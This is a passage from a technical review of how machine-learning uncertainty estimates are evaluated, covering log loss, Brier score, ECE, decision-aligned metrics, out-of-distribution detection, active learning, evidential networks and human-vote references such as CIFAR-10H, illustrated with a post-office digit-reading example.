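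The total cost of the ten letters can now be worked out for each of the three models:

| c | Cost of a miss relative to a needless check | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 0.10 | 9 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.30 | 2.3 | 1.40 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 0.45 | 1.2 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.55 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At c = 0.10, A sends every letter to the clerk, including eight that don't need checking, while C misses one wrong reading. A is cheaper than C when a miss costs more than eight needless checks, except when the ratio of miss cost to check cost is near 10,000 to 1, where both models send every letter to the clerk. Log loss gives expensive misses enough weight to rank A ahead of C, but the Brier score doesn't.

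B has the lowest loss over most of the range, but C does better at c = 0.45 because it gives one of its wrong readings a 50% chance of error, while B never goes above 40%. A score that concentrated its weight near c = 0.45 would rank C first.

A's loss is never lower than B's at any value of c. Every score of this kind therefore ranks B at least as high as A, whatever its weights, but ECE ranks A first. Werner Ehm and colleagues proposed plotting these losses against c in a Murphy diagram. If one model's curve is never above another's, the choice between them doesn't depend on the weights.

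### Testing scores against decisions

*Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a test for scores. A score is decision-aligned with a family of decisions if some weighting of those decisions always ranks models in the same order as the score, including ties. Log loss, the Brier score and accuracy pass for yes-or-no decisions, with the weights derived above. ECE and the AUROC for detecting errors fail for every weighting.

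Their proof uses the fact that the cost of checking one letter doesn't depend on the confidence given to any other letter, while a letter's effect on ECE depends on the other letters in its bin. Raising one confidence from 0.81 to 0.85 makes ECE worse if the bin's average confidence is already too high and better if it is too low. ECE therefore can't be written as a weighted average of separate costs.

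The criterion is strict because a score fails if it disagrees with the decision on even one conceivable set of predictions. For example, Schneider and colleagues use a dataset with no positive cases to show that all the usual scores fail for the task of picking the k most promising cases. Every choice from that dataset is equally worthless, but log loss and ECE still vary. A score that fails in this way could still agree with the decision on almost every real dataset.

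Their experiments measure how often the scores and decisions agree in practice. They trained ten kinds of model on each of five small tabular datasets for classification, and ten more on each of five for regression. They then compared the ranking of models by each score with the ranking by the value of the resulting decisions, using Kendall's τ. This is the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for no relation and −1 for reversed ones. (The paper describes a τ of 0.8 as 80% of pairs agreeing, but without ties it means 90%.)

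Schneider and colleagues also built new scores, called prior-weighted utility metrics, using weights they consider realistic. For yes-or-no decisions, the weights peak at c = 0.1, and 90% of the weight lies between cost ratios of about 29 to 1 and 1.7 to 1. The table shows the average of the median τ values they report for five datasets.

| Decision | Log loss | Brier score or mean squared error | ECE | Matching new score |
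|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no (classification) | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| Pick the top k (classification) | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.05 | 0.37 |
| Predict or abstain (regression) | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| Pick the top k (regression) | 0.22 | 0.48 | −0.04 | 0.91 |

For yes-or-no decisions, log loss and the Brier score did nearly as well as the purpose-built score and much better than ECE. In classification, log loss was nearly useless for choosing a few cases from many. In both regression tasks, mean squared error tracked the decisions better than log loss did, even though it ignores the uncertainty estimate.

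The new scores had an advantage in this comparison because Schneider and colleagues drew the costs of the test decisions from the same distributions they used as weights. When they raised the typical c from 0.1 to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the score for yes-or-no decisions lost some of its lead but stayed among the best.

Their case studies are a fairer test because the costs come from outside the experiment, and the results are more mixed. In credit approval, their yes-or-no score tracked the lender's returns best, even though one of the two datasets had costs far from those they had assumed. In choosing loans for a fixed budget, their matching score came second.

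The third study followed a wind farm selling electricity a day ahead during December 2024. The two new scores had a median τ of 0.16, compared with −0.16 for log loss and −0.24 for ECE. The 5th to 95th percentile range was −0.16 to 0.38 for one new score and −0.11 to 0.42 for the other. Schneider and colleagues call this agreement stable and positive, but in some resamples of the month the new scores tended to rank worse models above better ones. One month at one wind farm can't show that any of these scores is reliable for this purpose.

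AUROC does badly in these tests, but they don't cover its most natural use, which is ranking predictions by how likely they are to be wrong. The top-k task picks likely positives, such as loans that borrowers will repay, whereas a clerk with time for only 5% of the letters needs the likely mistakes. *Legitimate ground-truth-free metrics for deep uncertainty classification scoring* (Pignet, Regniez and Klein, 2025) proves that, with two classes, an uncertainty score gets the best possible error-detection AUROC exactly when it orders inputs by their true probability of error. AUROC is therefore a sound test of the order in which the clerk should take the letters.

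### Are the usual weights unreasonable?

Schneider and colleagues call the weights behind log loss, the Brier score and accuracy "pathological". Accuracy puts all its weight on a single value, and the Brier score weights every value equally. The weight in log loss grows without limit at the extremes, where, in their view, uncertainty estimates are least needed.

The charge is fair for accuracy, which is the same for A, B and C. It is partly fair for log loss, which may exaggerate the importance of C's mistake, depending on who is using the model. C's wrong reading at 0.9999 adds 9.21 to its total log loss, and 63% of that comes from decisions in which a miss is more than 29 times as bad as a needless check. That share matters little to a post office that never faces such decisions, but it might matter to a hospital, because a reading with a stated chance of error of one in ten thousand will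 go unchecked even when a miss would be disastrous.

The charge is weak for the Brier score. Its equal weights count as pathological only because the definition of "pathological" includes them, and they are a natural choice for a researcher who doesn't know how other people will use a model. They also treat the two classes alike, whereas the new yes-or-no score treats missing a positive case as the worse mistake, so swapping the labels "positive" and "negative" could change how it ranks models. That is appropriate when testing for a disease, but many benchmarks don't specify which class is worse to miss.

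Another practical advantage of fixed weights is that a researcher can't choose them to suit a new method. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that a strategically chosen weighting could favour certain models without readers noticing. They recommend stating the weights openly and reporting the resulting scores alongside log loss, the Brier score and ECE.

Their case is strongest where the decision is known. A post office that knows its costs should compare models at c = 0.1, or over a narrow range around it. For a general benchmark, log loss and the Brier score remain reasonable choices for yes-or-no decisions, and if they disagree, that suggests the ranking depends on the costs. ECE is harder to defend for choosing a model, because no set of costs would produce its rankings. It is still useful for diagnosing problems, since B's ECE shows that its confidence of 0.60 may need correcting.

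### When the prediction is a number

Regression models predict quantities, such as the weight of a parcel, and the usual scores have similar weaknesses there. If a model gives a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the parcel weighs y, then

log loss = ½ log(2πσ²) + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

The score depends on the units. Weighing the parcels in grams instead of kilograms adds log 1,000, or about 6.9, to every score, so one model's score means little without another model's score on the same data.

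Log loss also mixes the quality of the prediction with the quality of the uncertainty estimate. Suppose one model's errors have a standard deviation of 1 kg but it states 2 kg, while another's errors have a standard deviation of 2 kg and it correctly states 2 kg. Their expected log losses are 1.74 and 2.11. The first model gets the better (lower) score despite its wrong uncertainty estimate because its predictions are closer. This ranking may be right for someone buying a machine, but it is wrong for a researcher comparing how well the models estimate their own errors.

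Interval coverage has the opposite weakness, because it ignores how close the predictions are. Average width reveals absurdly wide intervals, such as the earlier one from zero to a tonne. But a model that gives every parcel the same interval can have the right coverage and a moderate average width, even though the interval is too wide for light parcels and too narrow for heavy ones.

Pernot (2023), in *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics*, shows such failures on 5,000 artificial data points whose noise varies with the input. The ratio of the variance of the errors to the average squared uncertainty should be close to 1. When he shuffled correct uncertainties at random among the predictions, this ratio was still 0.98. A stricter test divides each error by its own stated uncertainty before taking the variance. The result should also be close to 1, but for the shuffled data it was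 53.8.

Even the stricter test missed another fault. When Pernot replaced all the uncertainties with one constant, both figures were 1.00, although the constant was too large for some inputs and too small for others. He therefore recommends separate checks at each level of stated uncertainty, which he calls consistency, and for each kind of input, which he calls adaptivity. In practice these checks also need bins, and finer bins again show more detail but leave fewer cases in each.

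Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep regression*, compared scores on artificial data where they knew the true distribution. They trained a deep ensemble of five networks and an energy-based model, which can give a distribution of any shape. Calibration error here compares how often outcomes fall below each stated percentile with how often they should. AUSE, the area under the sparsification error curve, measures how well a model's uncertainty ranks its errors by size. The tester removes the most uncertain cases step by step, tracks the average error of the rest, and compares it with the average error when the largest errors are removed first. Lower is better for both scores.

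| Data | Model | AUSE | Calibration error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two branches | Ensemble | 0.007 | 0.023 | 0.81 |
| Two branches | Energy-based | 0.582 | 0.002 | −0.65 |
| Gap in training data | Ensemble | 0.602 | 0.015 | 36.4 |
| Gap in training data | Energy-based | 1.389 | 0.030 | 31.2 |

In the two-branch data, each outcome falls on one of two curves with equal probability. The ensemble predicts a single bell curve, which must be centered between the branches to cover both. Its errors and its stated uncertainty are both large where the branches are far apart, so its uncertainty ranks its errors almost perfectly. But it puts most of its probability where no outcomes occur, which worsens its calibration error and log loss. In the data with a gap, the ensemble does better on both AUSE and calibration error, while the energy-based model still does better on log loss. With only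 one trained model of each kind per dataset, these figures don't show which method is better, but they do show that the choice of score can change which model ranks first.

A model can even get a better AUSE than the true distribution. On data with constant noise, the energy-based model scored 0.571 and the true distribution 0.592, where lower is better. When every case is equally uncertain, the order in which cases are removed is arbitrary, so either can score better by chance. Pernot objects to comparing uncertainties with the largest errors at all, because a case with high uncertainty can have a small error by luck.

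Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues conclude that calibration error is the most stable and interpretable of the scores they tested, and that AUSE and log loss each have their uses. They advise against Spearman's rank correlation between uncertainty and error, which was close to zero even for the true distribution. Calibration error needs the same caution as ECE, because a model that ignores the parcel and always gives the overall distribution of parcel weights has an expected calibration error close to zero but is as unhelpful as model A.

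The continuous ranked probability score penalizes that model because it is a proper score, an extension of the Brier score to numerical predictions. It takes the squared error of the stated probability that the parcel weighs no more than t, and adds up these errors over all possible weights t. Like the Brier score, it is an average over decisions, in this case ones that depend on whether the parcel is above or below some limit. It counts all limits equally, so if the price of postage changes only at 2 kg, most of the score comes from limits that don't affect the post office's decision.

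## Whether uncertainty estimates help with the tasks they are meant for

A tester who doesn't know how bad each outcome of a decision would be can still use an uncertainty estimate for its intended task and measure the results. Bouvier and colleagues proposed judging estimates this way. Common tasks include selective prediction, out-of-distribution detection and active learning. Success shows that the whole system worked, but it is evidence of a good uncertainty estimate only under further assumptions, which differ by task.

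Hofman and colleagues tested a plain network and 23 other methods on the first two tasks, using ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They used the same base network, ResNet-50, for every method and averaged the results over three runs. The table shows some of the results.

| Method | Selective prediction | Detecting near foreign images | Detecting far foreign images |
|---|---|---|---|
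| Plain network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.914 | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.921 | 0.773 | 0.780 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.930 | 0.800 | 0.828 |
| Deep deterministic uncertainty | 0.928 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| Evidential network | 0.907 | 0.735 | 0.743 |
| Posterior network | 0.879 | 0.547 | 0.564 |

The first column shows the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of photographs declined, and the other two show AUROCs. Higher is better in all three columns. A credal wrapper turns the predictions of an ensemble into ranges of probabilities. Deep deterministic uncertainty measures how common an image's internal features were in the training data. A posterior network is related to the evidential network.

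### Selective prediction

Hofman and colleagues had each method decline the test photographs with the highest total uncertainty, and only six of the 23 methods beat the plain network. The best, the deep ensemble, was ahead by 0.008. Its average error rate on the photographs kept was 6.5%, about 11% lower than the plain network's 7.3%.

That difference reflects better uncertainty estimates only if the models are equally accurate before they decline anything. Suppose one model reads 96% of letters correctly and assigns its uncertainty at random. Declining letters doesn't change its accuracy, so its area is 0.96. A second model reads only 70% correctly but gives every mistake a higher uncertainty than every correct answer. Its area is 0.7 − 0.7 × log 0.7 = 0.95, which is lower than the first model's despite its better uncertainty estimates.

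The AUROC for detecting errors doesn't measure accuracy, so it can be higher for a worse classifier. Suppose a classifier misreads 10 letters in 100, and its uncertainty estimates separate those mistakes from the correct answers with an AUROC of 0.80. A change in training then causes 10 more mistakes, all with higher uncertainty than any correct answer. If nothing else changes, the AUROC rises to 0.90 while accuracy falls from 90% to 80%.

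Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) found this conflict in practice when they compared nineteen methods in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*. On ImageNet, most methods came within 0.014 of a plain network's AUROC for detecting errors. Evidential and posterior networks did considerably better, but they classified less accurately and lost their lead when methods were scored on accuracy after declining uncertain inputs.

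Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, argue that the combined score is the right one, because a user wants fewer undetected mistakes and doesn't care whether the classifier avoided them or the uncertainty estimate caught them. Their score is the average error rate among the inputs kept, which is one minus the area used above. They apply it to ConfidNet, which trains an extra network to predict whether the classifier is right. ConfidNet had beaten Monte Carlo dropout on AUROC. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate, and on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, dropout's average error rate was 6.7%, compared with 7.3% for ConfidNet.

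The combined score suits someone choosing a system to buy. A researcher comparing uncertainty estimates should test them on the same trained classifier, where both scores depend only on how the estimates rank the predictions. This isn't possible for methods such as ensembles, which change the classifier, so their scores will always mix accuracy and uncertainty to some extent.

### Failures on unfamiliar data

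Selective prediction is usually tested on images from the same source as the training data, but people usually want uncertainty estimates because a network may fail on other data. Jaeger and colleagues therefore scored failures under several kinds of distribution shift. They added noise and blur to photographs and showed the networks new varieties of familiar classes and, in the most extreme cases, classes they had never seen. The data included wildlife photographs from camera traps and microscope images of tissue.

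None of the methods taken from the literature beat plain softmax confidence across the whole range. On the wildlife photographs from familiar sources, for example, softmax confidence had an average error rate of 6.2%, compared with 14.3% for ConfidNet. Methods designed for out-of-distribution detection did best only when the inputs were very different from the training data. One of these uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's internal features are from those of the nearest training class, allowing for how much the features normally vary. For a network trained on house numbers and tested on both house numbers and everyday photographs, this score reduced the average error rate from 5.3% to 4.9%. For a network trained on groups of CIFAR-100 classes and tested on new members of those groups, it raised the rate from 7.0% to 15.8%.

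The result was easier to obtain because the study included no deep ensembles and counted two versions of softmax confidence as "the baseline", one of them averaged over 50 dropout passes. Neither version was always better. On tissue images from a new source, a vision transformer (a newer type of image network) had an average error rate of 6.3% with plain confidence and 30.4% with the dropout version. It is fair to conclude that softmax confidence is hard to beat consistently, but a user has to choose one version in advance and so still has to test which suits the data.

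Jaeger and colleagues also found that earlier comparisons may have underrated softmax confidence because of rounding. When a network is very confident, a computer can round many different probabilities to exactly 1, which loses their order. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, the error-detection AUROC was 94.9% with 64-bit numbers, 85.9% with the usual 32 bits and 69.3% with 16 bits. A new method that avoids softmax could therefore appear nine points better on this dataset with 32-bit numbers without ranking mistakes any better.

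### Detecting foreign inputs

Hofman and colleagues used epistemic uncertainty to detect out-of-distribution images, reasoning that it should be highest for kinds of input absent from the model's training data. The near out-of-distribution images came from classes similar to those in ImageNet or from a set that people had checked one by one to exclude ImageNet objects. The far ones were surface textures and photographs of wild species.

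The deep ensemble beat the plain network by 0.041 on far images but by only 0.006 on near ones. Temperature scaling, which uses a single network, closed more than half of the gap on far images, so much of the ensemble's advantage may come from better-scaled probabilities. The credal wrapper beat the plain network by at least 0.023 on both kinds of image.

The formula for epistemic uncertainty matters as much as the method. Suppose one network gives a digit a 90% chance of being a 7, another gives it 60%, and both put the rest on 1. The entropy formula gives an epistemic uncertainty of 0.063. Another common formula counts only the probability lost when the networks rank different answers first. Both rank 7 first, so it gives zero. Hofman and colleagues applied both formulas to the same ensembles, trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against CIFAR-100. The AUROC was 90.1% with entropy and 79.9% with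 the second formula. For Monte Carlo dropout, the figures were 83.8% and 60.8%. The choice of formula hardly affected selective prediction.

Even with a fixed formula, the test is open to two objections. The first is that it uses the wrong label. Jaeger and colleagues point out that most papers on out-of-distribution detection give catching a classifier's failures as their goal, but score whether a method detects images unlike the training data. The two labels differ whenever a classifier gets an unfamiliar image right. If the post office trained its machine on handwriting and the machine reads a typed 7 correctly, the test rewards it for flagging the letter, which sends a correct reading to the clerk. The test also rewards low uncertainty on familiar letters, even those the machine misreads.

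The objection is weaker when the foreign input belongs to a class that the network can't name. If someone writes a B in the postcode box, every answer the digit reader can give is wrong, so the foreign input is always misread. Hofman and colleagues used images of this kind. Mucsányi and colleagues instead used ImageNet photographs with moderate noise, blur and similar damage as their foreign inputs. A plain network still classified more than half of those correctly, so a method often scores better on their test for being uncertain about a right answer.

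Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, criticise the methods rather than the test. A classifier's uncertainty is about which known label fits an image best, not whether the image comes from the same source as the training data. Training a network only to tell the known classes apart does not require it to learn the latter. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect dogs. The network's internal features for dogs largely overlapped with those for cats, and detection using the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance.

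Uncertainty can also be high for familiar images. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so more than one label can be reasonable. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with foreign ones, uncertainty scores separated the two groups with an AUROC of about 0.6. In their broader test of 14 networks, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of foreign ones.

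Li and colleagues argue that replacing total uncertainty with epistemic uncertainty doesn't solve this. A Bayesian model becomes certain of its weights as its training data grows, so its epistemic uncertainty falls towards zero. Foreign images still exist, so the score must measure something other than whether an image is foreign. They tested this by fitting a Bayesian final layer to the features of a trained network, and detection got worse as the training data increased.

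The argument is strongest for models like that one, in which enough data determines every weight. A deep network has many weight settings that agree on all familiar images but differ on others, so the members of an ensemble can keep disagreeing about foreign images however much familiar data they have. This disagreement isn't guaranteed, because two networks may both learn that whiskers mean "cat" and confidently label the dog a cat.

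The obvious alternative is to train a network with an extra class for "anything else". Li and colleagues tried this with keyboards and porcupines as the known classes, and cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. The network recognised bottles and cans as foreign but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines. Developers who use this approach therefore need a good idea of which foreign inputs the network will receive.

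The two objections lead to different advice. If the post office wants to catch misread digits, uncertainty is a sensible tool, but the usual out-of-distribution test is a poor way to judge it. That test is appropriate if the post office wants to catch everything that isn't a digit, though a digit reader's uncertainty is unreliable for that. It can still be useful, since an AUROC of 0.82 is far better than chance, but a good result on one set of non-digit images is weak evidence of how well it will do on another.

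### Active learning

In active learning, the model starts with a few labelled examples and retrains from scratch after each round of new labels. The score is its average accuracy over the rounds. The reasoning is that epistemic uncertainty shows where new data will improve the model most.

Hofman and colleagues compared this with two simple strategies, random selection and margin sampling. Margin sampling picks the examples for which a model's two most probable answers are closest in probability. It needs only ordinary softmax probabilities. The table gives accuracies averaged over ten runs for the two tabular datasets and five for CIFAR-10.

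| Model and strategy | Handwritten letters (tabular) | Synthetic data (tabular) | CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, random | 0.934 | 0.875 | 0.794 |
| Plain network, margin | 0.959 | 0.890 | 0.815 |
| Deep ensemble, epistemic | 0.960 | 0.783 | 0.843 |
| Deep ensemble, total | 0.959 | 0.857 | 0.843 |
| Label smoothing, margin | 0.971 | 0.893 | 0.819 |

Label smoothing trains a single network to be less confident by moving a little of the target probability from the correct label to the others.

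Hofman and colleagues conclude that no method beats a plain network with margin sampling on the tabular data, and that most don't even beat random choice. Their figures support this for the synthetic dataset, if label smoothing with margin sampling counts as a variant of the same approach. On the letters dataset, however, most methods beat random choice, and Monte Carlo dropout scored slightly higher than the plain network with margin sampling (0.963 against 0.959). Different labelling budgets may explain part of this contrast. According to the appendix, the letters experiment ended with 11,000 labels and the synthetic one with 1,600, though the main text gives the larger budget for both.

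On the photographs, the ensemble was clearly ahead, but a better score can come from a better classifier as well as from better choices of photographs. Hofman and colleagues separated the two effects by having ensembles choose photographs at random. These ensembles matched the plain network with margin sampling, so most of the ensemble's lead over the plain network came from averaging several networks.

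The results are hard to reconcile with the usual argument for epistemic uncertainty. On the synthetic data, an ensemble that chose which points to label by epistemic uncertainty did worse than one that used total uncertainty, and both did worse than a plain network given labels for randomly chosen points. Hofman and colleagues suggest that aleatoric uncertainty is high near the boundaries between classes, where a new label helps place the boundary. They add that the estimates of epistemic uncertainty may have been poor, in which case choosing points by epistemic uncertainty could still be right in principle.

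They also warn against drawing strong conclusions from one dataset, or even one type of data, because the ranking of methods may change considerably. For example, deep deterministic uncertainty beat the plain network at detecting near foreign images when both had trained on CIFAR-10, with AUROCs of 0.899 and 0.872. On ImageNet, it scored 0.681 and the plain network scored 0.777. Mucsányi and colleagues compared the rankings of methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet across thirteen tasks, and the correlation was below 0.5 for nine of them.

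### Whether methods separate the two kinds of uncertainty

Out-of-distribution detection and active learning are supposed to test epistemic uncertainty in particular, which requires a method to separate it from aleatoric uncertainty. Mucsányi and colleagues tested whether twelve methods that give a spread of predictions can do this. They split each method's uncertainty with the entropy formula and compared how the two parts ranked the ImageNet test images. The rank correlation between the parts was at least 0.78 for every method and reached 0.99 for some, so an image with high "epistemic" uncertainty almost always had high "aleatoric" uncertainty too.

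Some correlation is expected because ImageNet has fewer training examples of the ambiguous kinds of image. Mucsányi and colleagues put this unavoidable correlation at no more than 0.45, by correlating the models' epistemic uncertainty with disagreement among human annotators. That limit is not firm, since it depends on the models' own estimates from another splitting formula, and noise in the annotators' votes would lower it. But 0.45 is well below 0.78, and another pair of scores, the Mahalanobis distance and the uncertainty of a plain network, had a correlation of only 0.15.

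Jaeger and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion by measuring performance. With Monte Carlo dropout, the aleatoric part of the uncertainty should be better at finding mistakes on familiar data, and the epistemic part should be better on shifted data. They observed the first pattern but not the second.

No method was best at every task in the comparison by Mucsányi and colleagues. The Mahalanobis distance was best at detecting damaged images but couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones on familiar images. It also had an advantage at detection, because its developers' procedure tunes it on examples unlike the training data, and in this comparison those examples had the same level of damage as the test images. Its lead disappeared at the next level of damage. Temperature scaling ranked mistakes no better than a plain network but was much better calibrated. Such differences are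 to be expected if the tasks have different requirements, and Mucsányi and colleagues accordingly recommend choosing a method for a precisely defined task.

The networks in these experiments were trained on plenty of data, so their epistemic uncertainty may be small and hard to measure. A method that fails to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty in such networks might still succeed when data are scarce.

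### Can a network learn its own epistemic uncertainty?

Evidential networks try to learn to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty directly, by predicting a distribution over probabilities. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) argues that the usual way of training them rewards false certainty.

Their example is a coin with an unknown chance θ of landing heads. The network gives a distribution over θ with mean m, and training compares it with each toss y (1 for heads, 0 for tails) by averaging the Brier score over that distribution:

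average of (θ − y)² = (m − y)² + variance of θ

The second term penalizes any uncertainty about θ. In an evidential network with two classes, the variance is m(1 − m)/(s + 1), where s is the sum of the two parameters and a larger s means more certainty. If 7 of 10 tosses were heads and m is 0.7, the average loss is 0.21 + 0.21/(s + 1), which is 0.229 for s = 10, 0.2102 for s = 1,000, and keeps falling as s grows. The loss is the same for 7,000 heads in 10,000 tosses. Training therefore pushes the network towards complete certainty about θ regardless of the number of tosses, although epistemic uncertainty should reflect that number.

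*On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), by the same three researchers, considers whether a different loss could help. It examines whether distributions over probabilities can have proper scoring rules of their own, and finds that labels carry too little information. Suppose a digit reader can't tell certain smudges apart. In one post office, each smudge is equally likely to be a 7 or a 1. In another, half the smudges are certainly 7s and half are certainly 1s. With one label per smudge, half the labels are 7s and half are 1s in both places. Any loss that compares the reader's prediction with one label at a time has the same expected value in both, so it can't favour a different answer in each.

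A developer can prevent false certainty by adding a penalty for moving too far from a prior distribution. Bengs and colleagues note that, with a suitable loss, this gives the ordinary Bayesian answer. But the prior then determines much of the uncertainty. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, a prior that treats all probabilities of heads as equally likely gives a standard deviation of 0.13, while a prior worth 50 earlier heads and 50 earlier tails gives 0.05. The tosses can't show which is correct, because epistemic uncertainty describes what the learner knows, not the coin. With thousands of tosses, the two priors would give almost the same answer, but an image classifier usually has only one example of each image and has to assume that similar images have similar probabilities.

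The benchmark results are consistent with this criticism but don't prove it. Evidential and posterior networks were among the worst at detecting foreign images in the comparison by Hofman and colleagues, who cite the argument. The best evidence in favor of these networks comes from tests by Mucsányi and colleagues, where both types were good at ranking mistakes, even with damaged images mixed in. That is a reason to consider them for error detection, though their advantage disappeared when the tests required similar classification accuracy. Their success at ranking mistakes doesn't answer the theoretical criticism, because a score can rank mistakes well without measuring how much the network knows.

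Deep ensembles avoid this specific fault because each member learns ordinary probabilities without having to predict its own epistemic uncertainty. But an ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty also depends on choices such as the type of network and how much the members differ at the start of training, and ordinary labels don't show how much the members should disagree.

### What fixing the task settles

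Much of the apparent conflict between these studies arises because they test uncertainty estimates for different purposes. A plain network can be nearly the best choice for declining doubtful photographs but a poor one for spotting textures, and evidential networks can rank their own mistakes well while still making many of them. If the post office wants as few misrouted letters as possible for a given amount of the clerk's time, it can compare machines by counting those letters, without settling whether a typed 7 counts as foreign or whether the uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic.

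Even after choosing a task, someone has to decide which data to test on. The post office still has to guess whether next year's letters will contain more typed digits, more smudges or more foreign postcodes, and the best method may differ for each. Researchers who publish a benchmark make that guess for everyone who uses the results.

The dispute about epistemic uncertainty also remains. If an ensemble detects textures well, its members disagree about them, which is useful to know, but many different amounts of disagreement would give the same ranking. Researchers can use ordinary labels to test whether a score is useful for a task, but not whether it measures epistemic uncertainty.

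## What an uncertainty estimate can be checked against

Testing whether an uncertainty estimate is correct, as well as useful, requires knowing the correct uncertainty. An ordinary test set doesn't provide this, because each input usually has only one label.

Suppose two models estimate the probability that each of two digits is a 7. The first digit is smudged, and 60% of the digits that look exactly like it are 7s, so its true probability is 0.6. The second digit is clear, with a true probability of 1.0. Both turn out to be 7s, so both get the label 1. The first model gives the true probabilities, and the second gives 0.9 for both digits. Their total log losses are 0.51 and 0.21, so the second model gets the better (lower) score even though its probabilities are wrong.

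The labels don't show which letter was uncertain either. The chance of getting two 1s is 0.60 under the true probabilities, 0.64 if each letter has a 0.8 probability of being a 1, and 1 if both are certain to be 1s. Each label rules out only that a 1 was impossible for that letter.

Scores based on single labels work only on average. If the tester could repeatedly draw new labels for these two letters, the true probabilities would average a total log loss of 0.67 and the other model 1.09. A large test set evens out luck in the same way, so log loss can rank models, but it can't show how close the better model is to the truth. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that log loss combines a model's own error with the randomness of the task, and on real data nobody knows how large that randomness is. For example, a log loss of 0.67 is the best possible on letters like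 the first one but very poor on plain 7s.

Researchers have used four substitutes for the missing probabilities: a nearly exact Bayesian calculation, votes from many people, simulated data, and outcomes observed after deployment.

### A nearly exact Bayesian calculation

Under probability theory, the prior, the architecture (the layout of the network) and the training data determine what a Bayesian neural network should predict. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) tried to calculate that prediction as exactly as they could. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which draws weight settings from the posterior by simulating a particle sliding over a surface defined by the posterior. The draws would be exact if the simulation ran forever. For CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes, the simulation ran on 512 specialised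 processors and used as much computation as 60 million passes through the data in ordinary training.

They then measured how closely methods that need less computation matched this reference. In the table, agreement is the share of photographs for which a method and the reference give the same top answer. Distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, averaged over photographs. The first row compares one run of the reference with its other two runs.

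| Method | Accuracy | Agreement | Distance | Accuracy, damaged photographs | Agreement, damaged photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% | 86.0% |
| Best cheap sampler | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 | 76.4% | 80.9% |
| Deep ensemble (50 networks) | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% | 79.3% |
| Variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.4% | 75.5% |
| Plain network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% | 72.0% |

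This comparison tests whether a method carries out the Bayesian calculation it is meant to approximate, which can't be checked against labels. Deep ensembles, which many researchers don't regard as Bayesian, came closer to the reference than variational inference, a standard Bayesian method that fits a simple distribution to the weights. But on damaged photographs the reference was six points less accurate than the ensemble and no better than a plain network, so a method can become less accurate as it gets closer to the reference.

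The reference is also less exact on unfamiliar inputs. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) re-examined the published draws. All three runs gave the same answer on 90% of the ordinary test photographs, but on fewer than 60% of those damaged in certain ways. Resampling the draws from a single run gave agreement above 94%, so the small number of draws doesn't explain the disagreement between runs. The runs had probably sampled different parts of the posterior. Izmailov and colleagues had found no clear sign of this in predictions on ordinary photographs, but epistemic uncertainty matters most on unfamiliar ones.

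Even an exact posterior would depend on the prior and the architecture. Izmailov and colleagues tried three different priors on a network that classified film reviews and found accuracies between 86.3% and 86.9%, and they argue that the architecture matters more than the prior. However, two priors can give the same accuracy but different uncertainty about a particular review. Charlie Steiner, in *Neural uncertainty estimation review article (for alignment)*, discusses a comparison on six data points in which a Bayesian network is labelled "ground truth". Each method was run with two different activation functions (the formula each unit applies to its input), and Steiner notes that this choice had a large effect, so each "ground truth" applied only to networks with the same activation function.

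### Votes from many people

Collecting more labels for each input is a more direct remedy. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, asked 2,571 online workers to classify the 10,000 test photographs of CIFAR-10. Each worker labelled 200 photographs, and obvious ones served as attention checks. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, has 511,400 votes, or about 51 per photograph. The photographs' low resolution was useful because people rarely disagree about sharp pictures of distinct objects.

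If 31 of 51 people see a cat in a photograph and 20 see a dog, 0.6 is clearly a better probability for "cat" than 0.99. But the standard deviation of the vote share is about 0.07, so 51 votes are too few to distinguish 0.6 from 0.65. If the true probability of "cat" were 0.94, all 51 people would say "cat" about 4% of the time.

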